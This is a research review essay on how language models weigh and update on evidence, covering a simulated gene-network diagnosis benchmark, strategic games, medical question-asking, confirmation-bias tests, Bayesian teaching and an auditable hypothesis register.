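Each system is a simulated organism with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. The genes raise or lower one another's activity through a network hidden from the model. A single fault, which may be a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is always on, makes at least one trait abnormal.

The model can run up to 31 experiments, enough to try every gene once with a few to spare. Each experiment can block, boost or dampen genes or switch on signals, and then shows the three traits. The model must name the faulty part and the type of fault before it can try a rescue, an intervention meant to return the traits to their healthy range. It therefore can't infer the diagnosis from whether a rescue works.

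All the names are invented, so the model cannot be sticking to a textbook answer. In a separate comparison of 320 sessions, using the names of real human genes made no difference.

An experiment helps identify a fault when the possible faults predict different results. Suppose gene A activates gene B, B activates gene C, and C raises a trait whose healthy value is 0.50. The trait reads 0.90, which would happen if either A or C were stuck at high activity. Boosting B would leave the reading at 0.90 in both cases. Blocking B would distinguish them. If A is stuck, the trait falls to 0.20 because A can no longer activate C through B, but if C is stuck, the trait stays at 0.90 because C no longer depends on B.

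Gogleva and colleagues call an experiment discriminating if the true fault and a rival fault predict readings that differ by more than 0.10 on at least one trait. They count a fault as a rival only if it also fits the initial readings.

### Rescue without diagnosis

Seven models each investigated 60 organisms, in 420 sessions total. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rescued all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus diagnosed only 55 per cent of them and Sonnet 35 per cent. The other five models also rescued more of these organisms than they diagnosed, although GPT-4o rescued and diagnosed too few for the difference to be meaningful.

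For example, if A is stuck in the three-gene case, dampening B may bring the trait back to 0.50. A model given this result may then conclude that the fault is in B, although B was only passing on the effect of A.

### Two explanations that failed

Too little exploration does not seem to explain the wrong diagnoses. Gogleva and colleagues compared sessions by the same model and found that those with more experiments were no more successful. Diagnosis was right in 26% of sessions with more experiments than that model's median and in 29% of those with fewer. Across models, which averaged between 7.4 and 24.1 experiments per session, those that ran more did tend to diagnose better.

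Another possibility is that no experiment could have revealed the fault. To check this, the researchers simulated every possible fault and every available intervention.

| What the simulations showed | Organisms | Diagnosis accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true fault fits the initial readings | 14 | 0.31 |
| Rival faults fit, but experiments can rule them all out | 39 | 0.30 |
| At least one rival fits and no experiment can rule it out | 7 | 0.12 |

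The fault was therefore identifiable in 53 of the 60 organisms. In 14 of these, someone who knew the network could have named the fault from the initial readings alone. The models did no better on those 14 than on the other 39, where the initial readings fit more than one fault.

"Identifiable" here means identifiable to someone who knows the network. The models had to learn about the network from their experiments, and Gogleva and colleagues did not calculate how much of it 31 experiments can reveal.

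### Evidence that the agents had and did not use

In 43 organisms, some experiments could rule out at least one rival fault. The agents ran 6,596 experiments on these organisms before giving a diagnosis, and 24.1 per cent could do this. Random choice would have given 19.2 per cent, so the agents hardly favoured experiments that could tell the faults apart.

They came across discriminating evidence anyway, in 91 per cent of sessions. This is less surprising than it sounds, since ten random experiments would include at least one discriminating result nearly 90 per cent of the time. But the diagnosis was right in only 30 per cent of the sessions that contained such evidence. In 97 per cent of these sessions, the evidence included a simple discriminating result, from changing just one gene or signal. The first discriminating result also came early, followed by a median of 16 more experiments.

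The 91 per cent includes every session in which one result separated the true fault from at least one rival, but organisms with rivals had 2.3 of them on average. Experiments could rule out every rival in 39 organisms, but in 15 of those, this took more than one experiment. Some agents may therefore have had relevant evidence but not enough to rule out every rival.

In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and changed its activity in a different way in each of experiments 5, 6 and 7. Each time, one trait came out closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected from a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments and then diagnosed G008, and the agent's rescue worked.

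The full record makes it less clear that the agent ignored a refutation. Its single-gene experiments before the diagnosis consistently favoured the true fault, but none separated the two faults by more than 0.10, so none was decisive.

Weak results can add up to strong evidence. Suppose two faults predict readings 0.08 apart, measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the reading exactly matches the true fault's prediction. The likelihood ratio is then 3.6, or 5.6 decibans. Three independent results like this total 16.7 decibans, which turns even odds into about 47 to 1. An agent that dismissed each result as inconclusive and kept no running total would miss the combined evidence. The decisive test came in experiment 22, when a trait measured 0.60 instead of the 0.79 that a fault in G008 predicted, but by then the agent could no longer change its diagnosis.

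### Single results with the predictions supplied

To find the step that failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models parts of the evidence with varying amounts of help. In the easiest test, the prompt named two possible faults, stated the reading each predicted for one experiment, and gave the observed reading. On 69 results that distinguished between the two faults, six models chose the right fault every time and DeepSeek V3 did so 97 per cent of the time.

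In another version, the prompt also identified one fault as the model's current hypothesis. Every model switched at least 94 per cent of the time when the result contradicted that hypothesis. When the result supported it, six models kept it at least 94 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek V3 kept it 74 per cent. The models could therefore compare two predictions with a result and change an answer accordingly. This doesn't show that they would as easily give up a hypothesis they had reached themselves and spent 20 experiments on.

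The models did much worse on 43 results that could not distinguish between the faults, whose predictions differed by at most 0.03. The correct answer was that the result left the fault undetermined, but the models usually picked the fault whose prediction was closer to the result. Their accuracy was only 0.30 to 0.53.

The scoring is a little harsh, because the closer prediction has slightly more support. With the same measurement error as before, a reading that exactly matches one of two predictions 0.03 apart favours that prediction by a factor of 1.2, or less than one deciban. Abandoning the assigned hypothesis on evidence this weak is less excusable, and each model did so in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases.

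### The full log with less and less help

The researchers then took one real session for each of the 43 organisms and cut it off just before the diagnosis. Opus 4.6 had produced 42 of these logs and Sonnet 4.6 the other one, with a median of 22 experiments each. All seven models read the same logs and answered three versions of the question:

- **Predictions supplied:** the prompt named two possible faults and stated what each predicted for every experiment in the log.
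- **Faults named:** the prompt named the same two faults but gave no predictions.
- **Open question:** the prompt asked for the fault without naming any candidates.

The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on the same organisms when it had run its own experiments.

| Model | Predictions supplied | Faults named | Open question | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
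| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

With the predictions supplied, accuracy was 0.88 to 1.00, so the length of the log was not a serious obstacle. Without them, accuracy fell to 0.51 to 0.74. Guessing between two faults would give 0.50, which is within the margin of error for at least four of the models. The same drop appeared when the researchers repeated both versions with logs from Qwen 3.5.

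The weaker models also did far better on the open question than in their own investigations. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.09 to 0.37 when it could read another model's log, so its low score was partly due to the experiments it chose to run.

### Why the predictions are probably the weak step

The versions with and without predictions used the same logs, the same two faults and the same possible answers. The models did well when they had the predictions and badly when they had to work them out, which suggests that working out the likelihoods is the difficult step. The difference between ProteinWorld, which states the likelihoods, and EDB-Bio, which does not, suggests the same thing.

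The likelihoods are hard to work out here because they depend on the network. In the example with three genes, a model can determine that a reading of 0.20 after blocking B points to A only if it has already worked out that B lies between A and C. Otherwise, the model has the reading in its log but can't determine which fault the reading favours.

The difficulty is with the kind of prediction that diagnosis requires. To diagnose an organism, a model must predict what the same organism would have done with a different fault, which no experiment on it can show directly. Before diagnosing, the models also had to predict the effects of combinations they had not tried, and Sonnet 4.6 got 92 per cent of the traits right to within 0.10. A simple program that blocked and boosted every gene, and knew the general form of the equations, got 93 per cent right but diagnosed only 10 per cent of the organisms.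 Extrapolating from earlier experiments can be enough to predict what an organism will do next.

Results from the version with predictions call for caution, however, because it also stated the size of the measurement errors and so gave more than one kind of help. It also made the task close to matching columns of numbers. Of the 180 cases in which the two predictions differed by at least 0.10, 174 favoured the true fault, so a model did not have to find one decisive result among many irrelevant ones.

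The prompts also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens and invited only brief reasoning. That may be too little room to reconstruct a network from 22 experiments, whereas comparing supplied numbers takes much less. The limit probably isn't the whole explanation, since Opus 4.6 did no better in its own full investigations than on the open question.

Qwen 3.5's scores are the hardest to reconcile with the explanation. On the open question, it named the right fault for 33 of the 43 organisms, out of around 40 possible faults. When it had only two faults to choose from, it was right for 23 organisms. If it could work out the answer without help, narrowing the choice to two should not have made the task harder. It may have reached its open diagnoses by a shortcut, without working out what each fault predicted, and then failed to use that shortcut when the prompt asked for a comparison.

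It is also unclear how well an ideal reasoner could do with these logs without already knowing the network. Some errors may come from not knowing enough about the network, even when the log contains a result that would be decisive to someone who did.

The organisms are also much simpler than real ones, and Gogleva and colleagues do not claim that the same failure rates apply to real biology. Each model investigated each organism only once, and newer models have replaced all seven.

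### Testing a cause in both directions

Agents correctly diagnosed the fault in 71% of sessions when they had both raised and lowered the faulty part's activity, compared with 4% when they had changed it in only one direction. This pattern held for every model, and no agent diagnosed a fault in a part it had not tested.

Changing the same gene in opposite directions might allow a direct comparison, which reduces the need to predict how the whole network behaves. But the finding is only a correlation. An agent that already suspects the right gene has reason to test it more thoroughly, so the correct suspicion may come before the two tests.

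The type of fault may also contribute to the gap. Agents could switch signals on but not off, so a session with a faulty signal could never count as tested in both directions. If faulty signals are harder to diagnose, this would widen the gap even if testing in both directions did not help. An experiment that required some agents to run both tests would be a better way to find out whether it helps.

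### Smaller updates over a long game

Giving a model the likelihoods does not guarantee that it will update correctly over a long series of observations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, three open-weight models played a repeated game against an opponent of one of two possible types. In one prompt, the first type chose action A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A therefore gave 3.5 decibans of evidence for the second type, and each B gave 2.9 decibans for the first.

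The models gave their moves without writing out any reasoning. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict the opponent's type from a model's activations. The estimated beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount after each action in the early rounds, but too little in later rounds. The prompt had already stated how each type would play, so a lack of predictions about each type's play cannot explain the small changes.

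One possible explanation is that the model tracks the proportion of A's rather than the total evidence. One more A raises the proportion from 1/2 to 2/3 after two rounds, but only from 10/20 to 11/21 after twenty. That A would shift a Bayesian's log-odds equally in both cases. This explanation would also fit the finding that models often misjudge how much evidence a long record of coin tosses provides.

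The task became harder when the models had to combine several pieces of information. With one stated strategy per type, the larger models' beliefs about the opponent were correct more than 75 per cent of the time. When each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65 per cent, although the prompt still gave all the probabilities. In a third version, the models received only the payoffs and had to work out how each type would play. Accuracy stayed low or fell further, sometimes almost to the level of guessing. The largest drop came before the models had to predict each type's play themselves, so making those predictions was not the only difficulty.

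### Beliefs that do not reach the action

The same study tested whether the models acted on the information they had. In another set of games, the probe estimated how often the opponent would play each action. Choosing the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama's moves closed only 34 per cent of the gap between random and optimal play.

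The model's preference for the letter A was partly responsible. The model often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but the probability was much lower when the action was labelled B. The model still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the estimated belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently increase the payoffs.

A probe can extract information that a model never uses, so calling its output a belief is debatable. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the probe alone, because the models also failed to make the best reply to the beliefs they stated. The gap between stated beliefs and actions largely closed for the newer GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions, but returned in games with three.

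A model can choose a good action without an accurate belief. In a version of the games that gave only the two types' payoffs, Llama's belief about the opponent's type was at its least accurate, yet it chose the best action 94 per cent of the time. Similarly, the models successfully rescued some organisms they had misdiagnosed.

### Asking for less useful evidence

A model may also fail to reach the right conclusion because it never requests the evidence that would change its answer. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) studied this with 181 medical cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the complete record. This time, the model started with only the patient's initial complaint and could request one piece of information at a time. The main text names GPT-5.5 as the model for this experiment, but the appendix names DeepSeek V3.2.

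After three requests, the model's diagnosis was right in 33.1 per cent of cases. For comparison, it read the complete record without the diagnosis and picked the three most useful facts. When it diagnosed the case afresh from those facts, it was right in 73.5 per cent of cases.

Part of the difference came from wasted requests. Only 58.7 per cent of the six requests per case produced a new fact, and the rest repeated a known fact or found nothing. But when Ling limited both conditions to the same number of facts, the facts picked from the complete record still led to the right diagnosis in 63.0 per cent of cases. In nearly two-thirds of cases, six requests did not uncover the fact the model had ranked as most useful.

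One patient had a painful, swollen ring finger after a tendon had torn away from the bone. The model's questions covered swelling, tenderness, imaging and signs of infection, and it diagnosed an infected joint. Its questions never brought out that the finger had caught in another player's jersey or that the patient could not bend its end joint. With those two facts, it gave the correct diagnosis. The evidence was poor partly because of the simulation, which returned the patient's blood pressure in response to a request for blood tests.

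However, having to write requests in free text was not the main problem. In a subset of 120 cases, Ling let the model choose from a menu of 103 types of information. Accuracy after three requests was 31.7 per cent with or without the menu.

The comparison with facts picked afterwards sets an unrealistically high standard. An engineer who knows that the site came back after the update was removed will rate the removal as a highly informative test, but she could not have known the result beforehand. Even an ideal questioner would sometimes ask about things that turn out to be normal. Ling therefore treats the 73.5 per cent as a reference point and does not suggest that better questions could close the whole gap.

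### When the missing fact arrives

Ling also added a missing fact to cases that the model had misdiagnosed. In a group of 33 cases, adding the most useful fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding another unseen fact from the same record. For the third most useful fact, the advantage was only 10.3 points. So the model could often revise a diagnosis once it had the right evidence.

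In the original sessions, the model received the most useful fact in a record 38 times while its diagnosis was wrong, and the diagnosis stayed wrong in 39.5 per cent of those instances. Some of these may not have been failures to update, because even the most useful fact may not settle a diagnosis by itself.

Ling's stated probabilities are too unstable to show much about individual updates. When the model assigned probabilities to the possible diagnoses twice from the same evidence, its leading diagnosis changed in 37.5 to 52.9 per cent of comparisons. The repeated answers were 0.37 to 0.45 bits apart on average, on a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Answers from before and after the first three requests were 0.53 bits apart. A tester who collected only one answer before the evidence and one after it could therefore mistake a lot of random variation for a response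 to the evidence.

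## What makes models update better

When Ling added a decisive fact to a case the model had misdiagnosed, the model often corrected the diagnosis. Advice on weighing evidence would not have helped earlier, because the model had not yet asked for that fact. A remedy therefore has to address the step that fails, and it should also leave beliefs unchanged when the evidence is not diagnostic. Some remedies do only the first. For instance, Gogleva and colleagues' models still misread inconclusive results even when the prompt supplied each fault's predictions.

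### Looking for evidence against a guess

In a 1960 study, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. People whose first announced rule was correct had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

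*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this task for language models. The model is shown a triple such as 79, 43, 31, which fits several rules: all the numbers are prime, all are positive, and none is larger than the one before. On each of 45 turns, the model guesses the hidden rule, proposes a triple and is told whether that triple fits the rule. The researchers measure confirmation bias with Wason's ratio, which is low when the model mostly proposes triples that fit its own guess.

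Suppose the model guesses that all the numbers must be prime, but the hidden rule is that they must be positive. If it tests another triple of primes, the answer will be "yes" under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If it tests 4, 6, 8, which contains no primes, the answer will still be "yes", and that refutes the guess.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that had helped people. The first, "Think in opposites", is to pick a property of the model's last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The second, "Dual goal", is to find two complementary rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. The table averages the results over six models that reasoned before answering and five that did not.

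| | No added instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning: rules found | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| With reasoning: ratio | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Without reasoning: rules found | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Without reasoning: ratio | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The paper's headline figure, an average rise from 42 to 56 per cent, matches the results only for models with reasoning. For models without reasoning, thinking in opposites helped a little and the dual goal made results slightly worse.

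Within each group, models with less confirmation bias found more rules. But the ratio does not fully explain success, because the models without reasoning had the higher ratio, which indicates less bias, and found far fewer rules. When the researchers switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, it found 41 per cent of the rules instead of 33, although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Wason's measure, the ratio between confirming and disconfirming tests, doesn't show how well the tests distinguish between rules. The triple 4, 6, 8 distinguishes "all positive" from "all prime" whichever one the model guesses, but it counts as confirming if the guess is "all positive" and disconfirming if the guess is "all prime". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a confirming test can refute a guess that is too broad, but they kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. A better instruction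 might be to look for a triple that fits one plausible rule but not another.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 models on triples that the same models had proposed when told to think in opposites. The trained models did about as well without the instruction as the originals had with it. Some of the improvement carried over to the Blicket test, where the task is to work out which objects switch on a machine, but there the instruction worked better than the training.

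The improvement also carried over to mathematics. The researchers told models when an answer was wrong and gave them up to five more attempts. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60 per cent after training, up from 33 per cent before. On a second set of problems, it went from 30 to 40 per cent. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were too small to be statistically significant.

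These results show that the models became more willing to abandon wrong answers, but not whether they also became more willing to abandon right ones. Nobody told a model that a correct solution was wrong. In the number game, a model succeeded if any of its guesses was right, even if it later dropped that guess. A model that changed its answers too easily would therefore score no worse.

### Calculating the update outside the model

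A language model can read the evidence and estimate its probability under each hypothesis, and a program can then apply Bayes' rule. Edwards proposed the same method with people making the estimates.

An early system of this kind is *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). A language model names the factors that bear on a question and gives rough probabilities, and a Bayesian network, which links variables by their probabilities, computes the final estimate. The researchers report estimates 30 per cent better than those the models gave directly.

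How one asks for the likelihoods matters. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) can update a forecast with this formula:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + α × (sum of the weights of evidence)

The constant α scales all the weights up or down. When the researchers asked the model for each weight directly, it gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign. They got better results by asking separately how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, each on a scale from 0 to 10. This fits the finding that models often fail to work out what each hypothesis predicts, since a single question about the ratio lets a model skip that step. But a typicality score is only a substitute for a probability, and the sum is exact only if each weight accounts for the earlier evidence.

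The program cannot correct a bad estimate. Suppose in the website case three independent findings each favour the update by a factor of 2. Together they favour it by a factor of 8, which should raise the engineer's belief from 0.20 to 0.67. The table shows what the program would calculate from a model's ratios, first with α = 1 and then with α = 0.5.

| Model's ratio for each finding | Posterior, α = 1 | Posterior, α = 0.5 |
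|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 4 (too strong) | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 (wrong direction) | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The arithmetic is right in every row. Halving the weights happens to correct the exaggerated ratios, but it distorts the accurate ones and barely helps when the model gets the direction wrong.

Irrelevant evidence causes a similar problem. If the model gives each of ten irrelevant customer complaints a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 1, each error is less than a deciban, but the program multiplies the ratios and raises the belief from 0.20 to 0.61. External calculation therefore meets the second standard only if the model recognizes which evidence is irrelevant. A person who read all ten complaints together might see that they added nothing. This may partly explain why learned heuristics often beat exact calculation in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

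### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Training can instead teach the model to combine evidence and act on the result by itself. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a model recommends flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights. It recommends one and then learns which flight the user chose. There are 624 possible users. For each feature, a user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference.

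The correct response to each choice is known here. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen a different flight. It then averages the remaining users' preferences and recommends the flight that best suits that average.

Qiu and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each user. In one version, the models imitated an oracle that knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In the other, which the researchers call Bayesian teaching, they imitated the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations. Training covered only flights. The hotel and shopping figures come from the final round.

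| Model | Training | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Oracle | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Oracle | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Oracle | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
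| | Bayesian | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |
| Bayesian Assistant | | 58 | 81 | | |

Guessing would score 33 per cent. Between the first round and the fifth, the untrained models improved by at most 2 percentage points, so they learned almost nothing from four further choices. The models trained with Bayesian teaching improved by 13 to 19 points, compared with 23 for the Bayesian Assistant. Human participants, tested on a subset of the users, improved from 39 to 47 per cent.

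The Bayesian Assistant works better as a teacher than the oracle, even though it is often wrong and the oracle is always right. In the first round, the oracle recommends a flight that nobody could have identified from the evidence, so a model that imitates it learns partly from information it will never have. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations depend only on what the model can also see. Qiu and colleagues had expected these educated guesses to teach the models to stay uncertain for longer.

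Several simpler remedies failed on the untrained Gemma. It recommended the right flight only 39 per cent of the time when told to reason step by step, and its score stayed at 37 per cent when it had 30 rounds instead of five. With the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user in the prompt, it still scored only 38 per cent. Gemma could restate the right belief but could not turn it into a recommendation. When the researchers asked it what the user preferred and let a program choose the flight from its answer, the score was 62 per cent.

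### What the training changed

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined which steps had improved in the trained versions of Gemma. Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84 per cent of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69 per cent of the time after training on correct answers.

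Probes estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its activations. Applying the Bayesian Assistant's decision formula to those beliefs raised agreement by only 2 points for the model with Bayesian teaching, but by 9 points for the other. The first model was therefore already using its beliefs about as well as the formula could, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs. The probes are imperfect, so some of those errors may come from the measurement.

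The researchers also inserted activations typical of a particular preference, such as one for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 0.77 on this test, while the model trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance, although the probes could decode its beliefs too.

Bayesian teaching also made Gemma more sensitive to how diagnostic each choice was. A choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals more about the user's attitude to price than a choice between flights that differ in every respect. Qiu and colleagues found that the untrained Gemma did not respond to such differences, while both trained versions did, and that the version trained with Bayesian teaching responded considerably more than the other.

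There is less evidence on the second standard. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that neither changing the order of the rounds nor replacing one of the user's choices with a random one significantly affected agreement with the Bayesian Assistant, but replacing three choices reduced it. Agreement is a poor measure when choices are random, though, because the Bayesian Assistant assumes that every choice reflects the user's preferences. A model that sensibly ignored a random choice could therefore agree with it less. A stricter test would add remarks irrelevant to the user's preferences and check that the recommendations stay the same.

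### A record for every change of belief

An agent that runs dozens of experiments can lose track of which result changed which belief. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) addresses this by making the agent keep a register. For each hypothesis, the agent enters a testable prediction, a probability and its reasons for that probability. When a result arrives, the agent attaches it to the hypothesis, marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and enters a new probability with an explanation. Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry.

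The software enforces two rules:

- A probability can change only when the agent attaches evidence, and the agent must certify that any calculation or analysis behind it is sound.
- The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further, but has to give a reason.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave the protocol to an agent running on GPT-5.5 and asked it to find out which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces predicts for a family of compounds, and why. They compared this agent with one that made and revised plans but had no register, running each three times. Of the planning agent's classified steps, 83 per cent were tests and none were explicit belief updates. The agent with the register followed a piece of evidence directly with a belief update 78 per cent of the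 time.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured updating. They counted every change to a registered probability as an update, and the planning agent had no registered probabilities to change. It may have revised its beliefs without writing them down. Still, the comparison shows that an agent may not record its beliefs unless asked.

A complete record does not show that the updates are the right size, because the agent assigns all the probabilities itself. In one example, a piece of evidence lowered a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16. An auditor can work out that the agent treated the evidence as 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. But the agent did not have to estimate either probability, so the auditor can't check whether 2.8 is reasonable. The agent can also close a hypothesis simply by entering 0.80.

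The certificate covers whether the agent set up a calculation properly and got a valid result, but not whether that result is diagnostic. Every rival hypothesis may have predicted the same result. The rule therefore prevents recorded beliefs from drifting when nothing new has arrived, but it doesn't prevent them from moving on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.

The agent never reversed its view of a hypothesis that it initially gave a probability above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that these hypotheses may have deserved their high priors, or that the agent may not have tested them severely enough. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones are a particular concern. They started at an average probability of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. That probability presumably reflects the evidence for the earlier hypotheses, so attaching the same evidence to the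 merged hypothesis would count it twice.

The protocol also works only if the agent uses it. In one of three runs, an agent using the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues found the same failure to use evidence in agents without a register, although unused results are easier to spot with one.

Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that an independent agent or a program could check the evidence. Another option is to require two likelihoods with each entry and have a program calculate the new probability. The likelihoods could still be wrong, but they would be recorded, so someone could challenge them.

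### From controlled tasks to open-ended work

The clearest gains come from tasks whose designers know the correct answer. Strong models can already update almost exactly on such tasks when they use reasoning and code, or when the counts are written out, so it is uncertain how much Bayesian teaching would help them. Qiu and colleagues trained only models with up to 9 billion parameters and leave open whether larger models and models trained to reason would benefit.

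Their web-shopping test is closer to ordinary use because it has real product descriptions, but the shoppers and their goals were artificial. Models trained directly on shopping conversations did even better. The benefits of Igoe and colleagues' training with proper scoring rules also carried over only partly to a new field.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. With them, the untrained models did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This works with most people but fails with simulated users, who are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. In ordinary use, a good prior can therefore make a failure to update hard to notice, and the prior works worst for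 people with unusual preferences. The models given Bayesian teaching did improve over the rounds and outperformed the Bayesian Assistant, which performs poorly with people whose choices contradict their stated preferences.

The protocol is the only one of these remedies that its designers tested in open-ended research, and the evidence from that test is more about how the agent worked than how accurate it was. The agent using the protocol checked its final explanations by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, but Takahara and Mizoguchi do not report whether the planning agent's explanations were any worse.

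Researchers could fill this gap by giving Zhang and Li's edited data files to agents with and without a register. Some files would have the decisive measurements reversed, and others would have only their rows shuffled. If the register helps, agents that have it should follow the reversed data more often when the question is about those data, without changing more of their answers on the shuffled files.
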